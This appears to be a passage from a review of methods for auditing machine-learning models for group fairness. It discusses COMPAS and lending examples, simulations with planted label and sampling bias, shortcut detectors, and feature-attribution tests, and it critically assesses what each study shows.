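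Error rates can become equal because a model's predictions for one group get worse. Hardt and colleagues argue that requiring equal error rates is useful because it gives a lender or court an incentive to collect better information about the group for which predictions are worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel tested that reasoning on the Broward County data with a model of violent reoffending. The model ranked defendants almost equally well in both groups. A randomly chosen Black defendant who reoffended scored higher than one who did not in 76% of cases, against 75% for white defendants. The false-positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants, because 21% of them were rearrested for violence, compared with 12% of white defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel then made the model use its inputs less, so that it became progressively worse at distinguishing Black defendants who reoffended from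 those who did not. The false-positive rates eventually became equal, but by then the ranking figure for Black defendants had dropped to 57%, barely better than chance.

Calibration can be abused in a different way. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants and bases its scores on postcode alone. If Black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated. Suppose the bank requires a 70% chance of repayment, and 60% of applicants in one postcode would repay. The bank rejects all of them, even if half have clean records and a 90% chance of repaying. If most Black applicants live there, the bank has excluded them with a calibrated score. Comparing approval rates would reveal a gap, but the bank could attribute it to a difference in risk. To refute that explanation, someone would have to know that the bank had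 ignored repayment records.

Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that accurate risk estimates sometimes must consider a protected attribute, which would show up as an input-use imbalance. COMPAS scores do not take sex into account, and women in Broward County with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that treats equal scores alike will therefore detain some women who are less likely to reoffend than the men it releases.

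Their argument assumes that the estimates measure the right thing. Courts observe arrests, not crimes, and Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same minor offences. A model that predicts arrests accurately can therefore overstate the risk that Black defendants will commit a crime. "True risk" also depends on the available features. A group's base rate fixes the average of its risk distribution, but the spread depends on how well the features distinguish its members. If a lender knows little about a group, the estimates for its members will cluster around the group's average, and the good borrowers among them may all fall below the threshold. Differences in error rates can thus reflect differences in base rates, thresholds, labels or input quality, and the counts alone do not distinguish these causes.

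### From possibility to frequency

These constructions all show that something can happen, and several use numbers chosen to make it happen exactly. Real features rarely swap distributions between two groups, and a postcode is seldom exactly as informative as a repayment record. But a problem can still go unnoticed without exact equality, because testers usually accept a small gap.

Training for accuracy does not necessarily prevent cancellation either. In the lender's group 2, repayment record and postcode each produce 20 mistakes per 100 applicants when used alone, and no rule that combines them makes fewer. An algorithm that only minimises the number of mistakes could therefore use either one, although an algorithm trained to estimate probabilities would use both. A real model's behaviour in such a case depends on its data and training method, and no theorem gives the frequency of cancellation.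 Özbulak and colleagues observed it in a set of 960 trained image classifiers, but finding out how common it is elsewhere, and whether the usual measures would detect it, requires experiments on models whose biases are known in advance.

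## Simulations: planted bias and metrics that disagree

A tester who finds a gap between groups in a real system often cannot tell whether it reflects bias or a genuine difference in base rates. In a simulation, the researcher avoids this problem by altering a data set in a known way, for instance by changing some people's labels, then training a model on it and applying the metrics. Because the researcher knows what bias was added, they can count how often a metric misses it and how often it falsely indicates bias in unaltered data.

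### Six metrics and two planted biases

In *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018), Hinnefeld, Mammo and two colleagues at the data firm Civis Analytics tested six metrics on records of 129,993 US citizens. Each record had a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the person was to sign up for a state agency's services. The researchers treated these scores as the truth and gave a positive label to everyone above 0.5. The base rate, or share of people with a positive label, was 54% among white people and 12% among Black people.

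The simulations included two kinds of planted bias. Label bias lowered the threshold for a positive label to 0.3 for white people and raised it to 0.7 for Black people, so a white person with a score of 0.4 counted as positive and a Black person with 0.6 did not. Sampling bias kept about 80% of the white people with high scores, 20% of the white people with low scores and all of the Black people. This raised the white base rate to about 82% and left the Black rate unchanged.

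They also ran the experiment on white people only, assigning "race" at random, to see what happens when base rates are equal. In both versions they prepared four data sets, one with no planted bias, one with sampling bias, one with label bias and one with both, and trained a simple classifier on part of each. They used the rest to compute the impact ratio and the gaps in average score, true-positive rate, false-positive rate and average residual (prediction minus label). They also computed normalised mutual information, which measures how much a person's group reveals about the prediction.

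When base rates were equal, the metrics worked fairly well. All six were lowest on the data set without planted bias, and all but the residual gap were highest on the one with both biases. Most changed about as much with label bias as with sampling bias.

With unequal base rates, all six metrics indicated substantial bias even in the data set with no planted bias. Most responded to sampling bias but barely to label bias. Five of the six still indicated the least bias in the unaltered data, but a practitioner has no clean copy of the data for comparison. Hinnefeld and Mammo conclude that detecting label bias is extremely difficult when base rates differ. They suggest using mutual information when a tester suspects sampling bias, and advise against the impact ratio when base rates are unequal.

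That advice rests on one data set, which a client's contract barred from publication, and the "true" scores came from an earlier model that could have been biased. The test labels had the same planted bias as the training labels, which helps explain the misses. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants would repay a loan, but the lender's records wrongly list 20 of them as defaulters. A model that reproduces the records perfectly approves the other 30. Its true-positive rate is 30/30 when measured against the records, but 30/50 when measured against who would actually repay.

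### Later tests with clean labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, planted bias in the data used to develop a model but not in the test labels. In seven data sets, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. One set contained census records in which 31% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000. The gap in true-positive rates between men and women was 0.08 with the original labels, 0.21 after the researchers flipped a fifth of the women's positive labels and 0.55 after they flipped all of them. Equal opportunity can therefore reveal label bias even when base rates differ widely, provided the test labels are trustworthy.

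The gap did not always grow. In the COMPAS data it was 0.17 with the original labels and 0.15 with all the positive labels of Black defendants flipped. The models did not receive the protected attribute, so the biased labels could not affect one group alone unless other features served as proxies for group membership. Those features distinguished a random man from a random woman 93% of the time in the census data, but distinguished Black from white defendants only 69% of the time in the COMPAS data. There, the flipped labels lowered the true-positive rate in both groups, and a comparison between groups cannot reveal harm that they share.

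Ceccon and colleagues propose that testers without clean labels compare how well a model separates positive from negative cases in each group, since wrong labels make a group's cases harder to separate. This measure rose with the share of flipped labels in nearly every data set, though hardly at all in COMPAS. It has no threshold for what counts as too high. They also accept that a tester may be unable to tell corrupted data from accurate data in which the groups really differ, which was also the difficulty in 2018.

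Biased test labels can make a worsening disparity look like an improvement. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to outline regions in photographs of faces, after shrinking the outlines in some of the women's labels. When they increased the share of shrunken outlines from 50% to 75%, the gap in scores between men and women fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points against the altered labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points against the original labels.

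The proposed remedy is to look for pixels where the label contradicts a confident prediction from a network trained on other images. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, this method flagged an error rate of 15.0% in the women's labels, up from 3.1% when none were shrunk, while the men's rate stayed near 3%. The signal weakened when all the women's outlines were shrunk, because the network had learned the altered outlines as normal.

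### Planted shortcuts

Other detectors examine a model's internal representations. The software package ShortKit-ML (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 20 methods for finding shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but aren't what the model should base its judgments on. The methods work on embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent images or other inputs. They include demographic parity and equalized odds.

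For the test with a known answer, Cajas and colleagues generated random embeddings instead of using images. They made a few of the numbers in the embeddings differ between two demographic groups by a chosen amount, from 0.2 to 2 standard deviations. The table gives the results of 12 detectors on 1,000 embeddings of 128 numbers each, with notes on longer embeddings.

| Detector | What it looks for | Smallest difference found in every run | False alarms with nothing planted |
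|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | Individual numbers that differ between groups | 0.2 | 40% of runs |
| Geometric analysis | Directions that separate the groups | 0.2 | None, but always with 256 numbers or more |
| Probe | Whether a classifier can predict the group | 0.5 | None |
| Frequency | A few numbers that separate the classes | 0.5 | Always with 512 numbers |
| Clustering | Clusters that match the groups | 0.8 | None |
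| Demographic parity | Unequal rates of positive predictions | 0.2 | Always |
| Bias direction; sufficient subsets | A main axis of group difference; a small set of numbers that is enough for a prediction | 0.2 | Always |
| Equalized odds | Unequal error rates | Never found one | None |
| Three training-based methods | Groups or cases that a model finds hard to learn | Never found one | None |

The demographic-parity detector flagged every planted shortcut, but it also raised an alarm when there was none, so its result could not show whether a shortcut was present. Equalized odds failed to flag shortcuts that had been planted. Cajas and colleagues explain that the artificial embeddings lack the prediction structure that equalized odds relies on, so this failure is weak evidence against the criterion in general.

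Whether combining detectors helped depended on the rule. According to ShortKit-ML's *Detection Methods Overview*, the software by default reports high risk once it counts two indicators. That rule raised a false alarm every time. Requiring agreement from at least seven of the 12 detectors produced no false alarms and caught every shortcut of 0.5 standard deviations or more, but missed those of 0.2. Three detectors always raised a flag and four never did, so with 128 numbers the seven-detector rule in effect requires agreement from four of the other five.

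Cajas and colleagues then ran 13 detectors on embeddings of real chest X-rays from two collections, looking for sex, age and race. Three of the detectors always flag, and between two and five of the other ten flagged each attribute. The statistical and geometric methods, which had been the most sensitive to planted shortcuts, flagged nothing. At least some of these results were misses, because a probe recovered sex almost perfectly from one network's embeddings. Equalized odds, which had found no planted shortcut, flagged all three attributes for five of the seven networks tested on the larger collection.

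Nobody knows which of these flags are correct, because the X-rays have no planted bias to check them against. Even a correct flag would show only that the embeddings contain information about a group. Finding out whether a model relies on that information requires experiments that change the encoding.

### Different verdicts on the same model

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) examines how fairness metrics disagree about two face-recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. Each pair of photographs gets a similarity score and is accepted as a match if the score is above a threshold. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the initial of their name (A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z). The experiment can therefore test how the metrics behave, but not whether the models are biased against any demographic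 group.

Alsayed's Fairness Disagreement Index rescales each metric so that the group with the lowest value gets 0 and the group with the highest gets 1. For a pair of metrics, D is the average difference between a group's two rescaled values, and R is the average difference between its two ranks. The index is then

FDI = average of (D + R) / 2 over all pairs of metrics

A value of 0 means complete agreement, and Alsayed treats values above 1 as substantial disagreement. For FaceNet the index fell from 1.14 to 1.10 as the threshold rose from 0.20 to 0.28. For ArcFace it ranged from 1.05 to 0.99. Alsayed does not report how often a verdict changed from fair to unfair.

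These values probably overstate the disagreement. Alsayed gives the following figures for one threshold:

| Initials | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| G–L | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| M–R | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| S–Z | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

All three metrics rank the groups in the same order. But better performance means higher accuracy and lower error rates, and the published formula doesn't reverse either scale to match the other. Applied literally to this table, the formula gives an index of 0.91. Replacing accuracy with the share of wrong decisions reduces the index to 0.02. The figures are also inconsistent, since a program with error rates of 5% and 3% must be right at least 95% of the time, not 90%.

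The metrics conflict more clearly when the threshold changes. Alsayed found that at strict thresholds, the gap in false-positive rates approached zero while the gap in false-negative rates approached one. A tester who looked only at false positives would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, provide better evidence, using published results for five face-recognition models and real groups. They compare three ways to measure the gap between women and men: the difference in error rates, their ratio, and the number of cases a tester would need to detect the gap with a standard statistical test. A larger number of cases indicates less bias. For white faces, each measure selects a different model as the least biased:

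| Model | Errors, women | Errors, men | Difference (points) | Ratio | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.33% | 13.78% | 9.6 | **1.69** | 279 |
| 4 | 7.33% | 4.22% | 3.1 | 1.74 | **946** |
| 5 | 4.22% | 1.22% | **3.0** | 3.46 | 462 |

Of the five models, model 1 is the best by ratio and the worst by difference, and the reverse is true of model 5. Across the Asian, Black, Indian and white groups, the least biased model is the same by both metrics only for Indian faces.

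These three measures all use the same two error rates, unlike the criteria in the impossibility theorems. The difference is how many more women than men per hundred the model fails to recognise, and the ratio compares a woman's risk of an error with a man's. Their disagreement shows that the conclusion about bias depends on the metric, but it doesn't show which metric is right. The right metric depends on the harm the tester wants to measure, and with a real model the tester has no planted bias to check the result against.

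### Biases that nobody planted

Planted biases are simpler than those that arise in practice. A researcher may flip labels at random within a group or shift a few numbers by a fixed amount. Real labelling errors tend to depend on how difficult a case is, who or what labelled it, and sometimes the model under test.

*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) found that a network outlined breast tumours less accurately in scans of younger patients. The measured gap between age groups was 40% larger when the outlines were scored against labels made by another program than when they were scored against experts' labels. With the shrunken face outlines, by contrast, the altered labels eventually made the gap look smaller than it was.

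Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, found a different distortion in neck scans. They scored a model's 76 outlines against experts' labels and again against labels from a second model, which had learned from some of the same expert labels. None of 63 statistical tests found a significant difference between groups with the experts' labels, but 11 did with the second model's labels, all for age. Yet the age gap had shrunk from 2.7 to 0.6 points. The two models made similar mistakes, so scores varied about four times less within each group and even a trivial gap became statistically significant. Flipping labels at random would not reproduce this error, because it comes from the similarity between the two models.

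These simulations also altered labels, samples or embeddings. None planted an imbalance in how a model uses its inputs, like the one in the lender's postcode model. Output metrics cannot detect such an imbalance, so researchers who plant one have to test measures based on feature attributions.

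## Comparing feature attributions between groups

An analyst can look for an input-use imbalance by computing feature attributions for everyone in a test set and checking whether they differ between groups. Researchers have built several diagnostics on this idea and tried them on real records and on artificial data with a known answer. The results depend heavily on which people the analyst compares, because an attribution reflects both the model's rule and the facts about the person.

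### Predicting the group from the attributions

Mougan and colleagues call their diagnostic the Equal Treatment Inspector. The analyst splits the data into three parts and trains the model under test on the first. On the second part, the analyst computes each person's Shapley values, leaves out any value for the protected attribute, and trains a classifier, the inspector, to predict the person's group from the rest. The analyst then tests the inspector on the third part.

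The AUC, or area under the curve, measures the inspector's performance. It is the probability that the inspector correctly ranks two people, one picked at random from each group, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Mougan and colleagues prove that if the attributions are independent of the group, every possible inspector has an AUC of 0.5, so a value significantly above 0.5 is evidence that the attributions depend on the group. Accuracy would be a worse measure when groups differ in size. If 90% of people belong to one group, an inspector that always names that group is right 90% of the time, but its AUC is still 0.5.

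The test needs no true labels, so it can be used on a model already in service. Mougan Navarro (2025) points out in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* that the true outcomes are unknown when new cases arrive. A lender can calculate attributions for this week's applicants, but not equal opportunity or equalized odds, which require those outcomes.

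To test the inspector on data with a known answer, Mougan and colleagues generated 10,000 records with three features. Two were unrelated to the group, and the researchers varied the third feature's correlation with it. When the outcome depended on all three features, the inspector's AUC rose with the correlation. When the outcome depended only on the two unrelated features, the AUC stayed near 0.5, even though the third feature was still in the data. A classifier that predicted the group from the raw inputs gave a false positive in the second case. The experiment shows that group differences in features that a model does not use do not affect the inspector. The experiment does not test for cancellation, because the model that used the third feature also had unequal outputs.

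Evidence of hidden differences comes from US census records. Mougan and colleagues trained models for four prediction tasks and compared nine pairs of racial groups on each. They also trained a classifier to predict the group from the model's output alone, which puts demographic parity on the same scale. These are five of the 36 comparisons:

| Prediction | Groups | AUC from attributions | AUC from outputs |
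|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Asian and other | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Same address as a year ago | Asian and mixed | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| In employment | Other and Black | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | White and mixed | 0.56 | 0.50 |

In 16 of the 36 comparisons, the AUC from attributions was above the researchers' threshold of 0.55 while the AUC from outputs was below it. An auditor who checked only demographic parity would have found little or nothing in these cases. But the AUC from attributions exceeded 0.55 in all 36, so a pass-or-fail result would not help the auditor decide which models need attention. When the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the inspector's AUC was 0.501, so it does not fail every comparison.

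The AUC also depends on the type of inspector. For one model, it ranged from 0.63 with a decision tree to 0.82 with logistic regression. A simple inspector can even fail to detect a complete separation between groups. Mougan and colleagues describe a model with the output x₁ − x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. People whose two features match form one group and always get an output of 0, while everyone else is in the other group and gets 1 or −1. Each attribution on its own has the same distribution in both groups, which is why the researchers insist on examining the attributions jointly. Logistic regression, their usual inspector, combines both attributions only as a weighted sum, and every choice of weights gives an AUC of 0.5 here. A classifier that can check whether the two features match would identify everyone's group.

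### One formula, different attributions

The lender's credit score shows why a high AUC doesn't prove as much as Ferrara (2026), a co-author of the inspector, claims. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* states that if the inspector beats chance, "it proves that the model is treating groups differently".

The lender applied one formula to everyone, but the groups' average incomes of 50 and 30 produced average attributions of +10 and −10. If incomes in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and payment records are the same in both groups, an inspector could use the attributions to predict which group a person belongs to with an AUC of 0.92.

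The AUC also doesn't measure how much a feature affects the scores. If the lender cut the weight on income to a hundredth of its value, every attribution to income would shrink by the same factor. The two sets of attributions would overlap as much as before, so a well-fitted inspector would still have an AUC of 0.92, even though income would barely affect anyone's score. In a linear model, any nonzero weight preserves all of the feature's information about the group.

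This may explain part of the census results. In the task of predicting whether someone has stayed at the same address, ancestry was one of the features that contributed most to the inspector's performance. Since ancestry is closely related to race, an inspector could predict race from the attributions to ancestry even if ancestry had little influence on the model's predictions. A high AUC is still a useful sign that a model relies on at least one possible proxy, but it does not show whether the model uses different rules for different groups.

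### Matching similar people

An analyst can separate the two explanations by comparing people whose inputs are alike. Suppose two applicants, one from each group, have the same income and one missed payment each, while the average applicant has two. Under the lender's single formula, both get an attribution of +10 for their payment record. The other model described earlier uses postcode to subtract 10 points per missed payment in the first group and 20 in the second. If the groups are equally large and have the same payment records, this model gives the applicant from the first group +12.5 for missed payments and +7.5 for postcode. The applicant from the second group gets +17.5 and −7.5. These differences come from the rule, because the applicants' finances are identical.

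Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, turn this comparison into a test called GPF_FAE, for group procedural fairness based on feature attribution explanations. It has four steps:

1. Pick 50 people at random from one group and find the most similar member of the other group for each, using the distance between their features.
2. Repeat this in the other direction, which gives 100 pairs.
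3. Compute everyone's attributions and measure how far apart the two groups' distributions are.
4. Shuffle the group labels many times and record how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones.

The score is the share from the last step, which is a p-value. Wang and colleagues consider the model's process unfair if the score is 0.05 or less.

The researchers built logistic regression models that included the protected attribute and raised its weight from zero in 50 steps, to create an imbalance of known size in how the models used their inputs. On all nine data sets, one artificial and eight real, the score fell as the weight increased. They also trained neural networks that should clearly pass or fail. The networks meant to pass used only features weakly correlated with the protected attribute, and scored at least 0.94 on eight of the nine data sets. The networks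 meant to fail all scored 0.012 or less, partly because the researchers had selected them by checking that the attributions to the protected attribute favoured one group.

When there is no difference to find, an ordinary p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages about 0.5. The averages here are close to 1 because matching makes the two sets of people more alike than two random samples would be. The test therefore produces few false alarms when the matches are good, but it can miss small differences. It also needs enough pairs. With only a few, some of the networks built to fail the test could pass, and the results became more stable as the researchers added pairs.

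### Where process and outcome come apart

Wang and colleagues also measured three outcome gaps for each network and counted a gap below 0.10 as fair. The verdicts on process and outcome often agreed, but not in these cases:

| Data and features | Process score | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true-positive rates | Average gap in true- and false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, weakly correlated features only | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.162 | 0.149 |
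| Dutch census, weakly correlated features only | 1.000 | 0.140 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| COMPAS, race included | 0.619 | 0.239 | 0.214 | 0.193 |
| Law students, race included | 0.422 | 0.201 | 0.104 | 0.240 |
| US incomes, sex included | 0.012 | 0.180 | 0.099 | 0.089 |
| German credit, altered sample, sex included | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.093 |

The researchers had expected the COMPAS network with race among its inputs to fail, but Black defendants and similar defendants of other races had similar attributions, and race did not push predictions up for one group and down for the other. They got a COMPAS network to fail only by rewarding it during training for a larger gap in positive predictions. They conclude that a model can use a sensitive feature without having an unfair process. This contradicts an earlier definition that judged a model's process by whether people consider its input features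 fair.

The score of 0.619 is weaker support for this than it seems. The COMPAS network without race scored 1.000 on the same kind of test, so the lower score could reflect a real but modest difference, poorer matches, or both. Still, the outcome gap of 0.239 is large compared with any difference found in the matched pairs. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the defendants' recorded histories, to which the network applied much the same rule.

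In the last two rows, the networks failed the process test even though the measures based on equal opportunity and equalized odds were both below 0.10. Critics of output metrics worry about this situation. But every network that failed the process test also had a gap in positive predictions above 0.10, so calculating all three outcome measures would have revealed a problem each time. The design made this likely, because the researchers resampled four of the data sets until the gap in the labels themselves exceeded 0.10.

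Testing each feature separately can show where a difference comes from. On the artificial data, this identified the protected attribute and its proxy in every run. On the US income data, it always identified sex and "relationship", a feature whose values include "husband" and "wife", but it identified others, such as race and working hours, in only some runs. When Wang and colleagues removed the identified features and retrained the networks, the process scores rose and outcome gaps generally narrowed, while accuracy fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

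### What matching leaves unresolved

Good matches require a lot of data. The German credit data set has only 1,000 people, 200 of them in the test set, and the network that should have passed scored only 0.525. When Wang and colleagues searched all 1,000 people for matches, the pairs became more alike and the same network's score rose to 0.708. They recommend searching at least 1,000 people. With a smaller sample, a low score can reflect differences between the matched people, which matching was supposed to remove.

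Even with perfect matches, the matching test would pass some models that many people would call discriminatory. The bank described earlier avoids Black applicants by scoring everyone on postcode alone. It would pass because a Black applicant and a white applicant from the same postcode would get identical attributions. The inspector would flag it, because attributions to postcode would reveal race. The inspector is therefore better at detecting reliance on a proxy, while the matching test is better at detecting different rules for similar people.

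Matching also assumes that the recorded inputs measure the same thing in both groups. If policing differs between groups, two defendants with the same number of prior arrests may have behaved differently, but a model that gives those arrests equal weight will still pass the comparison.

Somebody must also decide which differences between people are legitimate. Ferrara raises the same issue for rankings, such as lists of job applicants. The proposed test removes the part of both the ranking and the protected attribute that task-relevant features can explain, then checks whether the remainders are related. An employer that counts postcode as task-relevant will get a more favourable result than one that does not.

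### Searching for subgroups

The inspector and the matching test start with groups that the analyst has already chosen. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, instead search for subgroups in which a feature has an unusual influence. For each feature, their algorithm looks for the subgroup with the largest value of

feature importance disparity = |average attribution in the subgroup − average attribution in the whole data set|

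A subgroup can be defined by any weighted combination of protected attributes, as in the work on fairness gerrymandering. The analyst limits the subgroup's size, and ordinary learning algorithms usually make the search for subgroups feasible.

An example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork motivates the method. Suppose that teachers steer bright students in the majority towards finance and bright students in a small minority towards mathematics. A classifier that selects finance students will find most of the bright students but overlook those in the minority, because the relationship between subject and ability differs between the groups. An analyst who knew this could train a separate model for the minority or collect other information.

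Chang and colleagues verified the method on two artificial data sets, one in which a feature mattered equally everywhere and one with a planted disparity in a particular subgroup. They then tested it on 16 combinations of real data and importance measures. In the COMPAS data, the number of prior offences had a much larger average attribution in a subgroup that consisted largely of Native American and African American men and made up about 9% of the training data. Accuracy was only about 1% lower in this subgroup and the false-positive rate about 1% higher, so a standard audit could easily have missed the disparity. Training a separate model for the subgroup raised accuracy by 7% and lowered the false-positive rate by 7.5%, which suggests that the original model did not capture something about how prior offences relate to reoffending in that subgroup.

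Some of the other figures are harder to interpret. In US census data, one subgroup's average attribution to age was 225 times the overall average, because the overall average was almost zero. Positive and negative attributions offset each other in an average, so a feature can strongly affect individual predictions and still have an average attribution near zero. The findings also depend on the attribution method. For predictions of reoffending, two common methods both singled out age but identified different subgroups. One identified a subgroup of mainly Native American defendants, for whom the model predicted reoffending 16 percentage points less often than for defendants overall. The other identified a subgroup of mainly Asian American defendants, for whom the model predicted reoffending 37 points more often than for defendants overall.

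Chang and colleagues warn that a large disparity does not prove unfairness, because it may arise simply from a correlation between the feature and the attributes that define the subgroup. For example, a subgroup with more prior offences will have a higher average attribution to prior offences even if the model treats each offence alike. Most of the subgroups they found did have noticeably different error rates or calibration, but the differences did not always disadvantage the subgroup. They present the method as a way to decide where to investigate.

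One of their four importance measures partly avoids the objection. It fits a linear regression to the subgroup and another to the whole data set, then compares the coefficients. A coefficient describes how the predicted outcome changes with a feature. If income had the same linear relationship with the outcome everywhere, a difference in average income would not affect its coefficient. In Dwork's example, the coefficient for studying finance would differ between the groups. However, these regressions describe patterns in the data, which an existing model may not have learned.

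### Tracing an output gap to its features

If a tester has already found a gap in outputs, the next question is which features contribute to it. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, answer it by interfering with one feature at a time. For the occlusion score, they delete the feature and retrain the model. For the permutation score, they keep the feature but shuffle its values among people before retraining, so that it no longer carries information. Either way, the score is

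bias without the feature's information − bias of the original model

If the gap in approval rates is 0.20 with a feature and 0.12 without it, the feature's score is −0.08. The negative sign means the feature widened the gap.

Retraining a model for every feature is slow when there are many features. Little and colleagues therefore train thousands of small models, each on a random fifth of the people and a random fifth of the features. They can then score each feature without further training, by comparing the average bias of the models that did not include it with the average bias of all the models.

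In a simulation with ten features, five influenced the outcome, and two of those five also differed between groups. Both scores were strongly negative for those two. On the US income data, being recorded as a husband had the most negative occlusion score. Working hours contributed to the gap between men and women, but removing them would also reduce accuracy. On the German credit data, the size and duration of the loan helped accuracy without increasing the gap.

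These scores break down an output metric, in this case demographic parity, so they have the same blind spots. Suppose a model has learned to predict x₁ + x₂ in the example with swapped features, where the group differences cancel, and the analyst deletes x₁. A low value of x₂ now almost always indicates group 1, whose members have a high x₁, and a high value indicates group 2. A flexible model trained without x₁ would learn to correct for this, and its average predictions for the two groups would still be nearly equal. The occlusion score for x₁ would therefore be close to zero, as would the score for x₂.

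Scores based on retraining measure what would happen if the developer built the model without a feature. This helps a developer choose inputs, but an auditor who wants to know how a bank's current model treats applicants needs attributions for that model. If two features carry the same information, removing either one may change little, because the retrained model can rely on the other.

### Comparing people with the same true label

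Another answer to the objection about inputs is to compare only people with the same true label, as equalized odds does for outputs. Suppose average income is again 50 in group 1 and 30 in group 2, but in both groups it is 60 among people who would repay and 20 among people who would default. The overall difference arises only because 75% of group 1 would repay, compared with 25% of group 2. Among repayers, the average attribution to income is the same in both groups.

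If repayers in group 2 have an average income of only 50, the same formula still produces a disparity of 10 points. This disparity is still not evidence of different rules, but it is more troubling than the original 20 points. The model gives good borrowers in group 2 lower scores because income understates how reliable they are. The comparison also requires accurate labels. If the labels are wrong, an analyst might compare good borrowers in group 2 with real defaulters in group 1.

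*Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes a training method called FAIRX that uses the true label. FAIRX computes attributions by integrated gradients, which moves in small steps from a baseline to the person's actual inputs and adds up each feature's effect along the way. Each person gets two sets of attributions, one for each group. The baseline for each set is the average of that group's members who share the person's true label. The method rescales both sets to the same overall size and penalises the model for the distance between them. It also penalises unequal error rates.

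They compared FAIRX with ordinary training and five established fairness methods on four data sets. FAIRX reduced explanation disparity, their name for this distance, by about two-thirds or more on each data set, for example from 0.191 to 0.054 on the US income data. Its predictions were about as good as with ordinary training, but it barely changed the gap in error rates on the income data (from 0.142 to 0.141). The method that reduced that gap most, to 0.061, had an explanation disparity of 0.245, higher than with ordinary training. Across all 140 trained models, the gap in error rates accounted for only 5.9% of the variation in explanation disparity.

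In the most striking result, five methods tested on COMPAS had the same gap in error rates, 0.023, but explanation disparities from 0.034 to 0.193. This is weak evidence, because one of the inputs probably revealed the outcome the models were meant to predict, in which case most methods would make nearly identical predictions. The models scored 0.967 on F1, which combines precision with the true-positive rate, whereas a COMPAS network trained by Wang and colleagues was right only 68% of the time. The explanation disparity that Popoola and Sheppard report for ordinary training on COMPAS also differs between their main comparison (0.193) and a later experiment (0.030).

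A more serious problem is that the measure can show a disparity even when the model applies one formula to everyone, because it keeps the person fixed and changes the baseline. Suppose an applicant has an income of 70 and no missed payments, while the average repayer has an income of 60 in group 1 and 50 in group 2, with one missed payment in both. Under the lender's formula, the attributions to income and payment record are +10 and +10 against the first baseline, and +20 and +10 against the second. Income makes up half of the total in the first case and two-thirds in the second, and the whole disparity comes from the difference between the two average repayers. Training can reduce it by making the model rely less on income. That may be a reasonable goal if income understates the reliability of one group, but it is different from making a model apply the same reasoning to everyone.

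### Cancellation in 960 image classifiers

Özbulak and colleagues also compare people with the same true label, but use a common baseline. They trained 960 neural networks to test whether penalising attribution gaps adds anything to penalising output gaps. Half classified skin lesions as malignant or benign, with sex as the protected attribute, and half detected glaucoma in eye scans, with race as the protected attribute.

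The researchers used three existing penalties that push a network towards equalized odds, first alone and then with an added penalty on attribution gaps. The table shows the results for the networks they selected from each family, with equalized-odds differences in percentage points.

| Images | Output penalty | Equalized-odds difference, output penalty only | With attribution penalty | Cancellation ratio, output penalty only | With attribution penalty |
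|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | MeanEodd | 5.52 | 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Skin | Fairret | 5.90 | 3.79 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Skin | DiffEodd | 5.99 | 3.67 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Eye | MeanEodd | 8.30 | 6.09 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Eye | Fairret | 8.34 | 7.17 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Eye | DiffEodd | 7.20 | 6.55 | 0.83 | 0.44 |

Between 63% and 83% of the attribution gaps cancelled out with an output penalty alone. Adding the attribution penalty lowered that share in every case and reduced the equalized-odds difference by 9.0% to 38.7%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and negative cases, changed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

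These reductions are probably overstated. The researchers used the test data to choose the settings and decision threshold, taking those with the smallest equalized-odds difference among those with nearly the same balanced accuracy as ordinary training. A hospital would have to choose before seeing the test results. The comparison also favored the combined penalties. The researchers tried each output penalty at five strengths but each combination at 25 settings, because they paired every output strength with five attribution strengths. The best of 25 attempts will tend to beat the best of five even if the attribution penalty does nothing.

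A second analysis fixed the threshold at 0.5 and did not use the test data to select settings. It scored each family of networks by its range of good compromises between balanced accuracy and equalized odds. The attribution penalty improved this score by 1.5% to 10.6%, and all six confidence intervals were above zero. This is better evidence, but adding settings can raise a family's score and never lower it, so having 25 settings rather than five still favours the combined penalties. A fair comparison would give both kinds of training the same number of settings.

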